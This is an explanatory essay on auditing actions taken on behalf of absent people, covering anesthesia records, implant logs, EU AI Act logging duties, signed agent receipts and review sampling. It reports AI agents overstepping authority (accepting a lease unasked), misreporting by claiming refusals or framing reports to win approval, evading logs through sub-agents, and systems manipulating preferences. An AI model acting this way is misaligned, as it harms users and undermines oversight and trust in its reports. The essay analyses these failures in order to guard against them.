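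| What else could it have done? | The terms of the offer | Saved a draft until morning |
| Who could have stopped it? | The record of alerts to her phone | She could have, but the agent sent no alert |
| What has resulted? | The landlord | He has turned away another tenant |

A list of completed actions would show her that the agent accepted the lease, and little else. She also needs to know the deadline was Friday, because that means waiting until morning would have done no harm. The software version matters to other users too, because if the update caused the mistake, their agents may also be making it.

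### Asking the person it happened to

Hospitals can ask patients what they remember of an operation. The usual method is the Brice interview, which an anesthetist named Brice and two colleagues introduced in 1970. *The relationship between different bispectral index and the occurrence of dreams*, a trial protocol, uses a modified version with five questions. The interviewer asks for the last thing the patient remembers before going to sleep, the first thing she remembers on waking, anything she remembers in between, whether she dreamed, and whether the dream was pleasant. This order directs her attention to the gap in her memory without suggesting that anything went wrong.

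Under the protocol, researchers record awareness if staff confirm the event a patient describes, or if the researchers are convinced the memory is real. They record no awareness if her account is vague or probably concerns the minutes just before or after the operation. Patients can easily be wrong about when a remembered event happened. One woman in *Accidental Awareness Under General Anesthesia During Cesarean Section* heard people laughing, felt stitches going in and could not open her eyes. The researchers judged that this happened at the end of the operation, as the anesthetic wore off.

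Answers can also change. In the cesarean study, some patients reported possible awareness on a form after 24 hours, then chose a different answer after 72 hours. *Detection method of intraoperative awareness* compared the Brice interview with routine quality-control questions in 2,112 patients and concluded that the interview "seems superior". Among the men, three of the 508 given the Brice interview reported awareness, compared with none of the 410 asked the routine questions, but this difference could be due to chance.

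Interviews cannot detect an experience that the patient has forgotten, and *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask* does not count such an experience as awareness. Researchers also leave out some of the people least able to complain. *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams* describes interviews in the recovery room and again after 7 and 30 days, but the study excluded people with dementia, hearing impairments or speech impairments.

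Sleepers are also unreliable witnesses. Some in the Northwestern puzzle experiment failed to report dreams during which they had signaled. A person's report is still useful because no machine records what she felt, but her failure to remember anything is weak evidence that nothing happened.

### Four incomplete records

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it leaves out | Can the person read it? |
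|---|---|---|---|
| Automated anesthesia chart | The hospital | What the patient felt, and often the raw brain signal behind the BIS value | She can ask for a copy, but will probably need an anesthesiologist to explain it |
| Implant log | The implant, until the clinic downloads it | Brief changes, and readings the implant has written over | Usually only with the clinic's help |
| Sleep recording | The laboratory or the maker of the device | Dreams, weakened memories, and what the sounds did to anyone else in the room | Often only a summary or a score |
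| Agent trace, a log of the agent's steps | The company that runs the agent | What other services did with its requests | Often, but it may run to hundreds of steps |

The implant log has the tightest limits. Medtronic's Percept stores about 60 days of ten-minute averages, then overwrites the oldest. If the man with Parkinson's disease behaved strangely in March and sees his clinician in September, the March data will be gone and his wife's diary may be the best record left, unless someone downloaded the log in time.

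An anesthesia chart is much more detailed but can repeat the machine's errors. If BIS was misleadingly low, the chart would show a well-controlled anesthetic, so an auditor also needs evidence that does not depend on BIS.

Records of agents' actions tend to have gaps where one program hands work to another. Bucci and colleagues describe agents that start other agents, which act and then shut down, and the only evidence of who authorized them is lost. The main log may show ordinary activity by an authorized agent without recording that the agent passed part of the job to a tool its user had never heard of. Permissions and actions also tend to be recorded separately, so an investigator may be unable to establish that a particular permission covered an action and was still valid when the agent acted.

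### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory, but the requirement does not apply yet. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires the system's provider to keep any logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for organizations that use the system, such as hospitals.

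These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly. The law firm Cooley explains that this exemption covers a whole product model, so in 2029 a hospital could buy a new unit of an old model that has never had to meet the logging rules.

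The rules for medical devices may change again. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI medical devices count as high-risk under the AI Act because an outside body has to assess them. But the European Commission has proposed a separate reform that would apply the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warns that such exemptions could create new risks for patients.

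The Act will not cover all the systems that act on absent people. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, which probably excludes an implant that compares a signal with thresholds set by a clinician. A neural network that advised on propofol doses would probably be covered. An agent that answers personal email is generally not on the high-risk list, and the Act's duties for users do not apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. These articles may therefore not require any logging for the mailbox owner's agent, the least supervised of the four systems.

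Six months is also short for the man with the implant if he sees his clinician once a year, and a regulator could reasonably decide that implants need a longer period. The logging articles do not entitle him to read the logs, although EU data protection law lets people request their personal data.

### Signed receipts

Kaul and colleagues want anyone to be able to check why an agent's action went ahead. Their system, AgentBound, issues a new permission for each run under a standing delegation and produces a receipt each time it evaluates an action. For the advertising campaign that needed a person's approval, receipt r-1024 lists the delegation (d-118), the version of the owner's rules (version 3), the verdict under each, and the final decision.

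The receipt then goes through four steps:

1. The agent signs it with a private key.
2. AgentBound signs the receipt, the agent's signature and the decision together, so that a later change to any of them would make the signature check fail.
3. AgentBound stores it in a ledger that accepts additions but makes alterations evident.
4. An auditor checks the signatures, retrieves the exact delegation, rules and website description that the receipt refers to, and runs the recorded action through them again. The result should match the recorded decision.

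The fourth step, called replay, works because AgentBound's rules always give the same answer to the same input. A language model acting as the approver might answer differently each time, so an auditor who reran it and got a different answer could not tell whether someone had tampered with the record.

Signing permissions and requests together prevents an attacker from attaching a new request to somebody else's valid permissions. Bucci and colleagues describe a working system that was open to this attack because it signed the two separately. Its operators fixed this with a single signature over both.

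A successful replay proves that the stated rules, applied to the recorded action, produce the recorded decision, but not that the rules were wise. If the mailbox owner had written "accept whatever my landlord proposes", the two-year lease would pass every check. The recorded description may also be false. AgentBound's rules can depend on an action's declared risk or on how confident the agent is. If the agent's software described the lease as a routine letter, replay would use the same false description and confirm the original decision.

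A valid receipt also doesn't show that the record is complete. Kaul and colleagues assume that every action passes through AgentBound and that nobody has stolen the signing keys. An action that bypassed the system would leave no receipt, and the remaining receipts would still look valid. The example receipt also has no field for who approved the campaign, whether it ran, or which version of the agent's model proposed it. Receipts are therefore good evidence that the agent had authority to act, but poor evidence of what happened as a result. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published test results for the receipts.

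### Evidence from outside the system

An agent's own account of its actions is the easiest record to read, but often the least reliable. *AgentAbstain* describes agents that acted and then claimed to have refused. An agent's account can also be wrong because the agent doesn't know everything its actions caused. Suppose it asks an airline for a seat, receives no answer, and tries again. It reports one booking, but the airline received both requests and sold two seats.

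To catch this, someone has to compare the agent's report with records the agent did not write, such as the airline's bookings, a bank statement or the mail server's list of sent messages. They have to check in both directions. Looking up each reported booking in the airline's records would confirm the seat the agent mentioned, but the user would discover the second booking only by checking whether each booking in the airline's records appears in the report.

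The same applies to machines that make no claims in words. In the AsisTIVA case where the muscle relaxant never reached the patient, a log of pump movements would have shown a normal dose.

### How many actions should someone review?

Nobody can check every action this carefully, so a company might review a random sample. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad. The chance that a randomly chosen action is fine is 0.999, so the chance that a review of *n* actions finds at least one bad one is:

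1 − 0.999^*n*

| Actions reviewed | Chance of finding at least one bad action |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

If one action in 1,000 is bad on average, a review of 1,000 actions will find no bad ones more than a third of the time. Bad actions are not evenly spaced, so one batch may contain three and the next none. If reviewers read 3,000 actions and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of bad actions is below one in 1,000.

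This assumes that the reviewer recognizes a bad action. The testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer with the same detection rate would have to read about 22,000 actions to have a 95% chance of catching a bad one.

Random review suits companies better than individual users. If the mailbox owner's agent takes 50 actions a night, she would have to read every one for 60 nights to review 3,000, and by then the agent would probably have made about three serious mistakes. Even a company that finds one bad action still needs to search for similar cases to find the rest.

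Reviewers can find many more bad actions by concentrating on risky actions than by sampling at random. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions in a day, of which 100 are bad. A filter picks out 2,000 that involve money, home addresses or deletion, and 60 of the bad ones are among them. Careful reviewers who read all 2,000 could find those 60. If they read 2,000 chosen at random instead, they would find about two.

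The other 40 bad actions would be among the 98,000 that nobody reads. The filter covers only dangers that somebody thought of. Before Matt Robb's buyer turned up, a message arranging a keyboard sale might have looked like harmless chat. A filter that scores each action separately can also miss harm that builds up, such as a headband that slightly disturbs someone every night. The company should therefore also review some low-risk actions at random. Reading 1,000 of the 98,000 would give it about one chance in three of finding at least one of the 40.

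### Approving the lease after the fact

If the mailbox owner decides after the audit that $2,400 is a fair rent, under agency law she could ratify the acceptance, which means approving an action that an agent took without authority. Under the American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement, ratification gives the action the same effect as if the agent had been authorized from the start. The landlord may be able to hold her to the lease even if she doesn't ratify it, but the rules on ratification show what later approval must include to replace earlier consent.

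When she ratifies, she must have the capacity to decide, and she must accept the deal as a whole. She can't accept the new rent and reject the two-year term. She can ratify by conduct, such as paying the new rent, so she should be careful what she does before reading the lease.

She also has to know the material facts. If the agent reported the rent but not the two-year term, and she replied "fine", that reply would not bind her. It might bind her if she knew she hadn't read the details and approved anyway, because she would have knowingly taken the risk. A person who obtains ratification through misrepresentation can't rely on it.

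She might now lose $1,000 and her landlord's goodwill by undoing the lease, so she may approve it only to avoid those losses. Under the Restatement, a principal who ratifies to avoid a loss can still hold the agent responsible. The company behind her software should not treat that kind of approval as proof that its agent acted well.

Ratification was made for contracts, where the main question is who owes what to whom. It doesn't transfer well to actions that affect people's bodies and minds. A patient who learns that a student examined her while she was unconscious may forgive the hospital, decide not to complain, or agree to an examination next time. Those choices are hers, but the hospital still took away her chance to refuse, which consent protects and later approval cannot restore.

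Late approval can still serve as a check on people in authority. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, police who use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect's face must generally request authorization from a court or similar authority beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. The deadline and the consequences of refusal make this a much stronger check than a form someone signs months later. But the suspect has not consented, and officers may still remember a name after the data is deleted.

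### When an action produces its own approval

Relying on later approval also assumes that the action left the person's judgment intact. Patient X's implant gave her a euphoria she had not agreed to. If her doctor asks about it while it lasts, she may say that she has never felt better and wants it to continue, but the stimulation may have produced that answer.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A standard model of a learning system scores every outcome by one fixed set of preferences, but in their model the system's actions can change the person's preferences as well as her situation. In an invented example, X rates her day from 0 to 10 each evening for ten days, and her implant's new stimulation begins to affect her ratings on the second day.

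| How X's days are scored | Ordinary stimulation | New stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Her own rating each evening | 10 × 5 = 50 | 5 + 9 × 9 = 86 |
| The values she held beforehand | 10 × 5 = 50 | 5 + 9 × 2 = 23 |

An algorithm that learned to maximize her ratings would choose the new stimulation. Nobody would need to program it to manipulate her, because changing her preferences would be the easiest way to raise the score. Carroll and colleagues find that having a system plan less far ahead can partly reduce this incentive. They also compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and conclude that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious.

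X's doctors could judge the stimulation by the values she held before it. That would keep her euphoria from being taken as approval, but it would also count against some changes she had hoped for. A severely depressed person may see no value in friends or work, so a treatment that restored her interest in them would look like a mistake by the standards she held while ill.

They could turn off the new stimulation and ask X once its effects have worn off, when she could compare both states with a clearer head. Leentjens's patient made his choice with the stimulator off. But X might crave the euphoria for days, and her answer during that time would be little better than one she gave while euphoric. If a change never wears off, as may happen when a device alters a memory, the person has no unaffected state to return to.

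An independent reviewer would not be affected by the stimulation, but would need a standard to judge it by. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have agreed on. By such a standard, a device for treating depression does badly if it leaves the patient impulsive, even if she enjoys it. The weakness of such a review is that reviewers have their own ideas of a good life, and one who works for the device's maker has a reason to call the treatment a success.

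The second approach is the best place to start. The clinic can return X to the settings she knew, give the effect time to fade and ask her again. It should also set limits in advance based on her earlier values, for example by ruling out any stimulation that weakens her self-control. A reviewer is most useful when the effect will not fade, or when she keeps changing her mind. Even if she chooses the new stimulation, her choice covers only what happens from then on and does not count as consent to the first dose.

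An email agent can win approval for something it has already done by how it reports it. Suppose it accepts a two-year lease without asking the mailbox owner. She is less likely to object if it writes "Rent settled" than if it writes "I accepted a two-year lease without asking you." A company that trained its agents on users' ratings might reward the first message. A fairer test would show the owner the landlord's offer and ask what she would have wanted before telling her what the agent did.

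### Disclosure, repair and the next permission

The person should hear about an unauthorized action while she can still do something about it. The mailbox owner needs to know about the lease before her landlord makes further plans, and the landlord needs to know that she had not approved it. Even an accurate summary at the end of the month would come too late to help either of them much.

Disclosure is harder when the person remembers nothing. Suppose a chart shows that a paralyzed patient's propofol ran out for ten minutes, but she has no memory of the operation. Telling her could frighten her about an experience she may not have had. The anesthesiologist should still tell her, because the lapse could affect the plan for her next anesthetic and might help explain any later distress. If another patient does remember voices, the anesthesiologist should not dismiss her account just because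 her BIS looked normal.

Someone also has to repair the harm. Bucci and colleagues point out that sanctions can apply only to the person or institution behind an agent, not to the agent itself. If the company's update caused the mistake, the company should help the mailbox owner get out of the lease and pay what that costs. She should bear more of the cost if her own instruction clearly covered the lease, but her instruction to "handle routine requests" did not.

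Finally, she can change what the agent may do next time. She might add a rule that it must never accept anything longer than a month. If she decides to keep the apartment, the agent should not treat this as permission to sign the next lease. She can give it that power, but she should have to say so explicitly before the next offer arrives.
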